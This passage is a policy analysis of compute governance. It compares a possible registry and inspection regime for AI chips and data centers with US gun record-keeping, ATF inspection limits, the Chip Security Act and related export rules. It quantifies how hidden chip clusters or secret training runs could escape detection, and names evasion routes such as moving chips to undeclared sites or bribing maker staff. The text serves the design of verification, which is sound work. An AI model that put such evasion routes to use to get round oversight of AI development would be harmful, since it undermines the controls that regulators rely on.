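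Leaving records with sellers would also protect chip owners less than it protects gun owners. Gun records are spread among well over 100,000 licensees, but a handful of companies make most AI chips. If officials could ask one of them for its whole ledger, they would have something close to a list of first buyers the same day. Leaving chip records with makers would therefore protect owners only if the law limited what officials could request. A rule that let officials ask about only one serial number at a time, with a stated reason, would do that, but it would also prevent them from comparing totals.

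### One million chips, some of them hidden

Suppose that makers have sold one million chips in a country over several years and have complete ledgers of those sales. Owners must declare the chips they have, and their declarations total 940,000, which leaves 60,000 unaccounted for. Some of the chips have failed and been scrapped. Nobody recorded how many, but engineers think it was 3 to 7 percent of all those sold, or 30,000 to 70,000.

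The totals would be the same whether owners scrapped all 60,000 chips or scrapped only 30,000 and someone hid the rest. If each chip ran at an illustrative 10¹⁵ operations per second and the work were perfectly shared, 30,000 hidden chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days.

Only a gap of more than 70,000 would prove that someone was hiding chips, since scrap could explain anything smaller. If owners had scrapped just 30,000, the worst case for officials, a cheat could hide 40,000 more before the gap passed 70,000. So the totals would be certain to reveal a hidden cluster only if it had more than 40,000 chips. That threshold is the width of the range for scrap, 70,000 minus 30,000, so makers could not lower it by counting their sales more carefully.

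This uncertainty comes almost entirely from not knowing the true failure rate, rather than from chance. If every chip had the same known 5 percent risk of failing, independently of the others, the number of failures among a million would typically vary by only about 220. Better records of scrap would therefore help a great deal. Owners could, for example, be required to return dead chips to the maker, which would strike the serial numbers off its ledger. The table shows the smallest cluster that the totals would be sure to reveal, which shrinks as makers log more of the scrap, assuming the same uncertainty about the unlogged scrap.

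| Scrap that makers have logged | Range for the remaining scrap | Hidden cluster that the totals would be sure to reveal | Time for that cluster to run 10²⁶ operations | Time to run 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 to 70,000 | More than 40,000 chips | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 90 percent | 3,000 to 7,000 | More than 4,000 chips | 289 days | 3 days |
| 99 percent | 300 to 700 | More than 400 chips | About 8 years | 29 days |

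With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, good scrap records would make the comparison useful. A cheat who stayed under 4,000 chips would need most of a year to finish one run, and officials might learn of it in some other way before then. With a limit of 10²⁴, the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a cheat could finish a secret run in a month even with the best records in the table. The treaty's threshold of 16 chips is far too small for any comparison of totals to detect.

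The example also understates how hard the officials' job would be. An owner could move 10,000 chips to a secret site and go on declaring them at the old one. The gap would then not grow, and only an on-site count would expose the lie. A dishonest owner could also pay someone at the maker to log working chips as dead. Chips smuggled in from abroad would not appear in the country's sales total, so the comparison would have to cover every country and every maker, including makers that refused to share their figures.

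Serial numbers would improve on the totals. If declarations listed them, officials would know which 60,000 chips were missing and who first bought each one. Suppose one company bought 50,000 chips, scrapped 2,500 and hid 12,000. It would be missing 14,500 chips, and normal scrap would explain at most 3,500 of them. Officials would notice the discrepancy, even though the national totals could reliably reveal hidden chips only if there were at least 40,000. A careful cheat would respond by splitting the purchases among shell companies or buying secondhand.

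Sellers' ledgers show only the number of chips sold, which is one side of each of these comparisons. The number that owners still have comes from declarations, and a government file of declarations is a registry in the ordinary sense. That registry could be fairly coarse, because officials comparing totals would need only the number of chips each company holds, without serial numbers or addresses.

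Random checks might let officials do without a central list. They would draw serial numbers at random from the makers' ledgers, follow each chip through any resale records to its current owner, and ask the owner to produce the chip or prove that it was scrapped. If someone had hidden 1 percent of a million chips, 300 draws would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If someone had hidden 0.1 percent, or 1,000 chips, officials would need about 3,000 draws for the same chance.

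Random checks would leave officials with a few hundred or a few thousand entries instead of a million. But they would depart from the firearms model, because ATF traces a gun only for a criminal investigation, and a random check requires no suspicion. They would also require resellers to keep records, and an owner with enough notice could retrieve a hidden chip in time for the check.

### What officials could learn from chip sellers

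Sellers' records would work best against smuggling. If customs officers seized a crate of AI chips on its way to a country under export controls, they could use the serial numbers and the maker's records to identify the first buyer. If resellers also had to keep records, officers could then trace the chips to whoever sold them to the smuggler. Gun traces work in essentially the same way. Several seizures traced to one reseller would be a good reason to investigate that firm.

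GAO describes an ATF program that required extra information from dealers if police had traced at least 10 guns to them in a calendar year, each within three years of its sale. The extra reporting therefore fell only on a minority of dealers whose guns had quickly turned up in crimes. Everytown says that ATF suspended the program indefinitely in May 2025, and criticizes the suspension because the reports helped the agency trace secondhand guns. A chip law could likewise make extra reporting depend on a reseller's track record.

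Sellers' records would also help inspectors already inside a data center. The inspectors could read the serial numbers off the racks, ask the makers about a sample, and find any chips that had been sold to somebody else. They would still need the operator's own logs to learn what the chips were doing.

Officials who could only ask sellers about one chip at a time could not find an unreported cluster, or assure a foreign government that none existed. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, Chinese inspectors who could only ask Nvidia about individual chips would learn nothing about chips whose serial numbers they did not have. Each side would want the other's production totals and declared holdings, which would require some form of central list.

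The lower the limit, the more detailed the list would have to be. For a limit near 10²⁶ operations, makers' totals, strict scrap records and a short list of companies with thousands of chips might be enough. A limit near 10²⁴ would require frequent inspections and a list that included small owners, so leaving the records with sellers would spare owners very little.

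## Whether chip owners would resist as gun owners did

The politics of a registry depend heavily on who has to be on it. Gun owners had organizations that could bargain with the Treasury for years and then help force a bill past the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. Chip owners are mostly companies, and there are far fewer of them. How many a registry would cover depends on where the government sets the threshold. A limit on AI training of 10²⁴ operations would need a registry that included small owners.

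### Who would have to register at each threshold

GAO's estimate of 350 million firearms in 2013 gives a rough minimum for the number of gun owners. Even if a tenth of those guns had gone out of use and the average owner had ten, which is probably too high, more than 30 million people would own guns. They live in every state, and even Muskie, who defended ATF's budget in 1978, took care to mention them.

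Dividing the total number of chips by a threshold gives the maximum number of owners who could meet it. If the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents, a round figure chosen for illustration, at most 200 owners could each have 100,000. The table repeats the calculation for lower thresholds, using 1.4 kilowatts per chip and about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the 2025 draft treaty. The last column is a guess based on the prices.

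| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Power | Price of the chips | Most owners possible | Who would probably join the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | $3.1 billion | 200 | The biggest cloud and AI companies |
| 35,700 | 50 megawatts | $1.1 billion | 560 | Other large cloud companies and AI developers |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | $31 million | 20,000 | Smaller cloud companies, big banks and drug makers, some universities |
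| 16 | 22 kilowatts | $500,000 | 1.25 million | University departments, hospitals, start-ups, a few wealthy hobbyists |

The real numbers would be much lower, because the largest companies own many times the threshold. If owners with at least 1,000 chips hold 99 percent of the total, the remaining 200,000 chips could make up at most 12,500 holdings of 16. If they hold only 95 percent, the maximum is 62,500. Under either assumption, the registry would have fewer entries than ATF's list of nearly 129,000 licensees. Even at the treaty's threshold, then, the number of chip owners would be closer to the number of gun dealers than to the number of gun owners.

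Resistance would change as the registration threshold fell. Two hundred companies cannot swing an election, but they can hire lobbyists, sue and threaten to build elsewhere. If the registry also covered university departments and hospitals, members of Congress in every state could hear objections from local institutions. Neither group could easily defeat a registry by ignoring it. The police could not search every home if millions of gun owners refused to register, but a company would struggle to hide its chips because its accountants, staff and supplier would know about them.

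The table leaves out people who rent computing time, who far outnumber owners. A rule that made cloud companies identify their customers could bring renters into the dispute.

### How efficiency gains lower the threshold

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry 2024), a comment filed for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, argues for stricter checks on chips over time because capable models need less and less computing. To prevent anyone from reaching a particular level of capability, a government would have to keep lowering its threshold.

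If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a training run that needs 1,000 H100-equivalents today will need 1,000/*g*ᵗ after *t* years, assuming it takes the same number of days. The time until 16 are enough is log(1,000/16) divided by log(*g*), which is about 3.8 years if *g* is 3 and about 2.3 years if *g* is 6. Both rates are assumptions, and a slower one would only delay the problem.

By the same calculation, a threshold tied to capability would fall to a single H100-equivalent after about 6.3 years at the slower rate and 3.9 years at the faster one. It would then cover anyone with one powerful processor, and the comparison with gun owners would be close. The extrapolation may well fail before then. A large model has to fit in the chips' memory, some methods that save computing on a big cluster may not work on a small one, and a ban on large training runs could slow the research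 that produces the gains. A government might also care only about models more capable than those already on the market, and then its threshold need not fall.

Falling prices would add owners even if the threshold stayed the same. If an H100-equivalent cost half as much, 16 of them would cost $250,000, and more laboratories and small firms could afford them.

A fixed threshold would therefore work poorly in a statute. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act took seven years to pass, and in that time a threefold annual gain compounds to a 2,187-fold gain. Letting an agency adjust the threshold would solve that problem, but the agency could then extend the list to small owners without another vote in Congress, a risk similar to that of the 1978 plan.

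### The 2024 reporting proposal and the 1978 plan

The federal government has already tried to require reports from the largest cluster owners. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers and from anyone with a very large cluster. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

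Developers would have reported their training activities, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would have reported its location and total computing power. Reports would have been due every quarter and covered plans for the next six months. BIS could then have sent more detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with no changes.

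The proposal took its technical conditions from the executive order. As Chaudhry quotes the order, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were connected by a fast network, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is 100,000 chips, as shown in the top row of the table. The number would be somewhat smaller if officials counted low-precision integer operations, which the same chip performs faster.

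The procedure resembled ATF's plan of 1978. Both agencies relied on an older, general power to demand reports. BIS's came from the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. Both agencies wanted quarterly filings, even from businesses with nothing new to report. But ATF's list would have covered every sale by every licensee without naming private buyers, while BIS's would have given the owner and location of only the very largest clusters.

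In the 1980s the NRA tolerated partial collection but not complete collection, and by that standard the Commerce proposal was the more tolerable kind of list. It was also less likely to expose private individuals, and BIS promised to treat the reports as confidential. BIS still expected objections on this point. It described the information as extremely sensitive and asked the public how to store it.

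Companies had until October 11 to comment on the proposal. Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, recommended a registry of large clusters that would record the individual processors inside them. Chip makers would report large purchases, owners would report large resales, and data centers would report how many chips of each model they had. Cloud companies would check the identity of domestic customers who used substantial computing power and ask what they planned to do with it. BIS could compare the reports with one another and later with location checks built into the chips. This went well beyond the proposal, which would have collected a cluster's total computing power without a list of its parts. It would also have covered cloud customers who own no chips.

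The proposal had not become a final rule by November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order, and with it the instruction that BIS had been carrying out.

Congress stopped the 1978 plan by refusing to fund it, and kept refusing until it had a permanent ban. The 2024 proposal lost its basis when Trump took office and revoked the order behind it. Reporting on clusters was a small part of that order, so the revocation is weak evidence of how chip owners feel about a registry. A later president could still give Commerce a similar instruction as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

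### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's opposition

Congress has been more willing to track chips that leave the country. On May 15, 2025, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Exporters need permission to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them elsewhere and send them there. The bill would require a way to detect such smuggling.

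The sponsors of the Chip Security Act made concessions on the method and deadline for location verification. The version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Huizenga's office required every covered chip to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and let exporters use physical inventories or a company's own certification instead of timed signals. The draft also stated that the bill did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. That addressed much of what Nvidia's security chief complained about the following month.

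The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, helped lead the bill and worked with Nvidia's staff on the technical questions. He says they told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia's later conduct fits his account better than the association's.

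The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26 by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, had endorsed it the day before as a way to make export controls more effective against China. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would include it along with two other chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

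In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defense bill. The act would have let American buyers purchase advanced chips before Chinese buyers could. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against him, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Banks gave that figure during an argument. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), a report on a small AI news site, describes a similar campaign in September 2026 by Nvidia and its competitor AMD against the new chip provisions.

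This time the company lost its standing in Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang resigned in November over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Huang has said he never believed she was a spy. On the day of the reinstatement, the bill's Republican Senate sponsor, Tom Cotton, called on Congress to pass it (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). A week later Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software for locating chips. It also signaled that it might support export limits, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI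 chips* called a notable shift.

On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the final defense package, the last leader whose agreement it needed. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the three bills had changed little. Negotiators had not published the text and both chambers still had to vote on it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

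The scandal cannot explain the unanimous committee vote, which came seven months earlier. It probably explains why Nvidia, which had stopped the Gain AI Act, could not stop this bill at the last stage. Nvidia's influence came from money and its chief executive's access to the president, and it fell within weeks of the scandal. A movement of gun owners is harder to weaken that way. The NRA's allies kept a bill alive from 1979 to 1986 through changes in the presidency, in control of the Senate and in the bill itself.

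Nvidia's position also differed from that of gun owners, who opposed being listed themselves. Nvidia was defending its sales, and as the chipmaker it would have to build and run the tracking system. It already has a list of its customers, so it had no reason to object to one on privacy grounds.

### A government record of chips abroad

The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep something close to a registry. The bill's House sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered a version for the defense bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of covered chips with "the location and current end-user of each such product". The 2025 draft already included the record, but it let Commerce demand information only from companies with export permission. The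 2026 text relaxes the deadlines but lets Commerce demand information from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security.

This record would include an American company that ran a data center in Malaysia, but not one that kept all its chips in Texas. The bill's requirements apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and under its closing provisions, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to apply those requirements to chips in the United States.

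That wording is weaker than the ban in section 926(a), because it means only that the bill does not direct Commerce to cover domestic chips, whereas a ban would forbid it. The sentence allowing the record also refers to covered chips in general. But Commerce could demand information only about chips on their way to, or already in, a foreign country, so it could not use that power to make domestic owners report theirs. If the final text keeps this structure, a domestic registry would need some other legal authority.

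Support for tracking exports is therefore weak evidence of support for tracking at home. The bill's backers want to keep advanced chips from a rival country, and most of the burden would fall on foreign customers, who cannot vote in American elections. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States". The gun laws show that Americans can support controls on exports without accepting a domestic registry. The government has licensed arms exports throughout the forty years in which it could not list the owners of ordinary guns at home.

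Opponents of registries could still reasonably worry that the record would be expanded. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the bill who says she has no legal background, argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty on AI. Gun owners warn about this kind of new use, and here it has been proposed before the list exists. Smuggling could also give Commerce a practical reason to ask for records of domestic sales, because someone who bought chips in Texas as an ordinary customer and carried them abroad would stay off the record until an official noticed the export.

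### Reporting as the price of an exemption

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule against a workaround in which Chinese companies rent time on advanced chips in other countries instead of buying them. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that an exporter now needs a license to send chips to a data center anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 750 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶.

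The threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the 2024 proposal, but it applies to foreign customers. The rule requires data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, without creating a public or government list of them. In an advisory on Mondaq, a law firm had already told operators that they should know which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purposes. Export law is pushing private companies to keep records that officials could ask for, much as gun dealers do.

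The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to reach forbidden buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions, which is easier than getting a license. A company that wants to put chips in Malaysia therefore has a reason to file reports, whereas an American who owned a rifle in 1978 had nothing to gain from ATF's reports. Registered machine guns are a closer comparison, since they are legal to own only if registered.

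A domestic registry could offer similar rewards, such as quicker permits or power connections for owners who register. This might win over large companies, but it would do little to persuade a university department that already has its 20 chips and wants nothing further from the government.

Other countries may adopt domestic reporting first. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

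### What voters dislike about data centers

The closest American proposal to a domestic list in 2026 is an environmental bill. H.R. 9183, which Representative Don Beyer of Virginia introduced in June with Representative Nanette Barragán of California, would require AI data centers with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency. A 2024 Senate bill would have made reporting voluntary (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The new bill would let the agency fine an operator whose report was six months late, though it does not set an amount.

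Fifty megawatts can power about 35,700 chips, so the reports would come from companies in the second row of the table and above. The reports would cover environmental effects and would not have to list chips or their owners. But the agency would publish them, apart from confidential business information, and anyone could estimate a site's computing capacity from its electricity use. By contrast, Congress restricts even the release of ATF's gun trace data.

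The bill had not left committee by late November, but Democrats take control of the House in January, and Barragán sits on one of the two committees that received it. Other proposals show that the public mood has turned. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats blocked it. On December 3 Trump signed a law on construction permits that will require new data centers to have a plan to cover the cost of their added demand or build their own power supply, according to Neenan (2026), *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*.

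Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centers and did not cover which way voters leaned or their views on registries. The Rasmussen poll on gun confiscation asked directly about a list. A comparable poll on chips would have to ask separately about a list of sites and a list of owners or customers.

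A voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill would probably welcome a law that made the owner report the chips inside. But the same voter might object to a federal file on who rents computing time. Lau and colleagues note that many winning candidates campaigned on digital surveillance as well as data centers. Few people outside the industry are likely to defend the privacy of a company with 100,000 chips the way millions of gun owners defended one another's.

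State right-to-compute laws show that some legislators will defend computer owners in general, but these legislators would find it much easier to campaign for a university laboratory with 20 chips than for a data center. The laboratory would draw about 28 kilowatts, raise nobody's electricity bill, and have to register if the threshold were 16 chips.

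## How often inspectors may visit gun dealers and data centers

If a university laboratory registered its 20 chips, officials would still have to examine the chips, or records of their use, to learn what the laboratory was doing with them. ATF has the same problem with gun dealers. It knows their addresses, but to learn whether they keep honest records, it has to send investigators to compare each dealer's log, Forms 4473 and guns in stock. The 1986 law allows ATF to make one of these routine visits, called compliance inspections, per dealer in any 12 months without suspicion of a crime.

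### Bargaining over the annual visit

Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, inspectors could examine a dealer's records and stock "at all reasonable times". They needed no warrant or reason and could return as often as they liked.

According to Hardy, the NRA mainly wanted to stop ATF from using inspections to harass dealers or to go on "fishing expeditions" for technical violations. If a dealer has recorded 5,000 sales and made a mistake in one of every thousand, about five records are wrong, and an inspector who keeps returning will eventually find them. Before 1986, a record-keeping error could be a felony, and lower courts had held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the dealer knew he was breaking the law.

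The earliest versions of the 1986 law would have ended routine inspections. To enter without a warrant, an inspector would have needed reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a violation. The NRA and the Treasury soon agreed that ATF could also visit without cause to investigate somebody other than the dealer or to make "courtesy inspections", in which it would point out errors but impose no penalty.

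The Senate Judiciary Committee's bill then turned the courtesy inspection into an annual one, which ATF could make after giving reasonable notice. ATF could not bring criminal charges over what it found unless the dealer had sold a gun to someone legally barred from having one. The Treasury replied that if a dealer failed to keep records, it might be impossible to show who had bought the guns. The next version of the bill therefore let prosecutors charge willful record-keeping violations as well.

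Since 1986, section 923(g) of Title 18 has generally required ATF to get a warrant from a federal magistrate before inspecting a dealer. The magistrate must find reasonable cause to expect evidence of a violation. ATF needs no warrant for the yearly check of a dealer's records, for an inquiry during a criminal investigation of someone other than the dealer, or for tracing a particular gun in a genuine criminal investigation. In 1994 Congress also let ATF check a dealer's records of a gun at any time if investigators had traced the gun to that dealer. Hardy writes that the 1986 exceptions "nearly swallow this rule", but he thinks the rule still serves its main purpose of preventing harassment.

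The final text does not require the advance notice that the committee had offered dealers, but it gives them other protections. An inspector may take away only records that are material evidence of a violation, and must give the dealer copies within a reasonable time, because a dealer cannot lawfully trade without a log. Congress also reduced dealers' record-keeping offenses to misdemeanors and gave dealers who lose their licenses the right to have a federal court consider the case anew.

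### Nine to fifteen years between visits

ATF inspects gun dealers far less often than the law allows. It inspected 8,472 in fiscal year 2025, according to *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities*, an article in Smoking Gun, an outlet of the gun-control group Everytown. At that rate, ATF would need about 15 years to visit all 128,960 licensees it counted for fiscal year 2024.

That average overstates the wait for a typical gun shop, because many licensees are collectors. Smoking Gun's *ATF Found Violations in One in Five Gun Dealer Inspections* counts 76,729 licensees who could deal in firearms in fiscal year 2023, made up of 50,309 dealers, 6,417 pawnbrokers and 20,003 makers. If ATF visited only these businesses, the average gap between visits would be about nine years.

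ATF has for decades left long gaps between inspections of gun dealers. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2004 that ATF had inspected about 4.5 percent of licensees in fiscal year 2002, a pace at which it would have needed more than 22 years to reach them all. The inspector general's 2013 report found that more than 58 percent of licensees had gone at least five years without an inspection. ATF was inspecting dealers more often by then. *Blindfolded, and with One Hand Tied Behind the Back* (Stachelberg, Gerney and Parsons 2013), a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, counted 13,100 inspections in 2011, or about one every five years for each of 69,000 dealers.

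Staffing explains much of the recent decline in inspections. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) lists 857 industry operations investigators, the employees who inspect dealers, and ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 722. The number of investigators fell by 16 percent in a year, and inspections fell by 13 percent. At the 2025 pace of about 12 inspections per investigator, ATF would need about 6,500 investigators to visit every dealer, pawnbroker and maker once a year.

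ATF's budget therefore limits inspections much more than the law does. ATF made about 11 percent of the routine visits to these businesses that section 923(g) would have allowed. But funding more investigators might not close the gap. In 2011 about 600 inspectors averaged nearly 22 visits each, almost twice the 2025 figure. Inspectors also have to vet license applicants and inspect explosives businesses, as Stachelberg and colleagues point out, and a thorough inspection of a large shop takes longer than a brief visit to a small one.

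The legal limit on routine inspections applies even to the dealers ATF most wants to revisit. Stachelberg and colleagues describe research from the late 1990s showing that a small fraction of dealers had first sold most of the guns recovered at crime scenes. If ATF finds dozens of guns missing from one of these dealers in March, it cannot make another routine visit until the following March. It can return sooner only with a warrant, a trace or another reason the law accepts.

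### What inspectors find

Inspectors found violations in 44 percent of the 2025 inspections, according to Smoking Gun. Its article on fiscal year 2023 gave a share of one in five, so either dealers did much worse in 2025 or the two articles used different counts. Training slides by NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, list 8,473 inspections in 2025, of which 4,604 found no violations, 1,553 ended in a report of violations and 667 in a warning letter.

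Inspectors also count guns. During the 2011 inspections, dealers could not at first account for about 177,500 guns. Further investigation reduced that number to 18,500, so roughly nine out of ten apparent losses had an innocent explanation. In 2012, inspectors could not account for 997 guns at a single dealer. A gun used in the 2002 Washington-area sniper shootings had disappeared from a Tacoma shop that lost track of 238 guns in three years.

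Having dealers count their own stock every year could make up for rare inspections, and the Clinton administration proposed requiring it. Since 2004, an appropriations rider has forbidden ATF to do so.

A dealer may care more about what happens after an inspection than about how often inspectors come. In 2021 the Biden administration adopted a zero-tolerance policy for dealers who willfully broke any of five important rules. The news outlet The Trace (2024) lists selling a gun without a background check and failing to keep accurate sales records among the violations. Refusing to let ATF inspect was another. ATF revoked three times as many licenses in fiscal year 2022 as the year before, although it inspected a similar number of stores.

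NSSF argued that the policy punished minor clerical errors, such as a transposed serial number or a missing date on a Form 4473, which inspectors had previously asked dealers to correct. The policy was supposed to cover only willful violations, so much of the dispute was over whether a repeated error counted as willful. According to NSSF's slides, ATF revoked 445 licenses from 2021 to 2024, and another 1,661 dealers surrendered theirs. Some may have done so to avoid revocation, but others were probably retiring or closing for ordinary reasons.

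The Trump administration repealed the policy in April 2025. ATF can still revoke a license, and NSSF's slides list 14 willful violations that can lead an inspector to recommend revocation. Both administrations changed policy without Congress changing section 923(g) or the requirement that a violation be willful. The yearly limit on visits therefore did not protect dealers from a stricter policy on penalties.

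### Warrants and closely regulated businesses

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. Corporations can invoke it, though they cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination that nearly undid the 1934 gun registry. Officials ordinarily need a warrant to search a business, but the Supreme Court has made an exception for a few closely regulated industries.

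The exception began with the liquor trade in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), after federal agents broke the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom because he refused to open it. The Court said that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of the trade, but had chosen to fine people who refused entry and had not authorized agents to break in.

Two years later, *United States v. Biswell* extended the exception to guns. An agent asked a New Mexico pawnbroker to open a locked storeroom and showed him the inspection section of the Gun Control Act. The pawnbroker opened the storeroom, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles. The Court upheld the search because inspectors needed surprise to deter violations and a dealer who accepts a federal license knows inspections come with it. The 1986 law thus gave dealers more protection than the Constitution required.

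The Court refused to extend the exception to workplaces in general. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), it held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical business without consent. A judge could issue the warrant without suspicion of a violation if the agency had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

*New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about an automobile junkyard, set out the current test for warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation. The law must also be an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

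In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because running one posed no clear and significant risk to the public, and general rules on licenses, taxes and sanitation were not enough. A hotel was entitled to have a neutral official review a demand before it could be punished for refusing. Police who feared that a hotel would alter its register could guard the register until the review.

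Under *Patel*, data centers as a whole would almost certainly not count as a closely regulated industry. They follow building codes, environmental permits and export rules, but so do many other businesses, and most data centers store email and company records that don't endanger anyone.

Warrantless inspections might have a better chance of being upheld if Congress licensed only clusters large enough for dangerous training and wrote detailed rules for running them. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections, the Court rejected the idea that an industry must be old to qualify, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry with enormous potential dangers. That would help answer the objection that the AI industry has no history of close regulation. The outcome would probably depend on whether judges considered large training runs comparably dangerous, which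 would be harder to show for a university laboratory with 20 chips than for a cluster of 100,000.

The mining law in *Dewey* also differs from the gun law by setting a minimum number of inspections, four a year for each underground mine and two for each surface mine. The agency must therefore find the staff to carry them out, whereas the yearly maximum for gun dealers leaves ATF free to visit a dealer once in 15 years.

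If data centers did not qualify, officials could still inspect them at random with a warrant under *Barlow's*. A judge can issue that warrant without telling the owner, so inspections could still be a surprise. The main drawbacks would be paperwork and the risk that a judge found the selection plan arbitrary. To get records, officials could probably demand a log under *Patel*, let the operator contest the demand, and guard the log until a judge ruled.

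### The odds of walking in on a training run

Suppose a law let inspectors make one surprise visit a year to each data center, on a random day, and they recognized any prohibited training they saw. Their chance of catching a prohibited run would be its length in days divided by 365, or about 25 percent for a 90-day run and about 8 percent for a 30-day run.

At an illustrative rate of 10¹⁵ operations per chip per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 90 days on about 12,900 chips and 30 days on about 38,600. Inspectors would be least likely to catch the companies with the most chips, because those companies could finish a run soonest. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in about 28 hours.

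If inspectors make *n* visits a year on independently chosen days, the chance that at least one falls within a run of *d* days is 1 − (1 − *d*/365)ⁿ.

| Random visits a year | 90-day run | 30-day run | 28-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 68% | 29% | 1% |
| 12 | 97% | 64% | 4% |
| 52 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 15% |

A rule copied from section 923(g) would do worse than the first row of the table. After a routine visit, a gun dealer knows that ATF cannot make another for 12 months. A data center operator under the same rule could start a 90-day run the next morning with no risk of a routine visit. Choosing one random day in each calendar year would help only slightly. The next visit could not come until the following year, so an operator who began a 90-day run right after a visit would have about a 3 percent chance of another before the run ended.

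Officials could avoid this problem by drawing lots every day, giving each operator a 1-in-365 chance of a visit. Operators would still average one visit a year, but a 90-day run would face a 22 percent chance of inspection no matter when the last visit had been. Some operators would get no visits in a year and others would get two or three, more than a limit of one visit in 12 months would allow.

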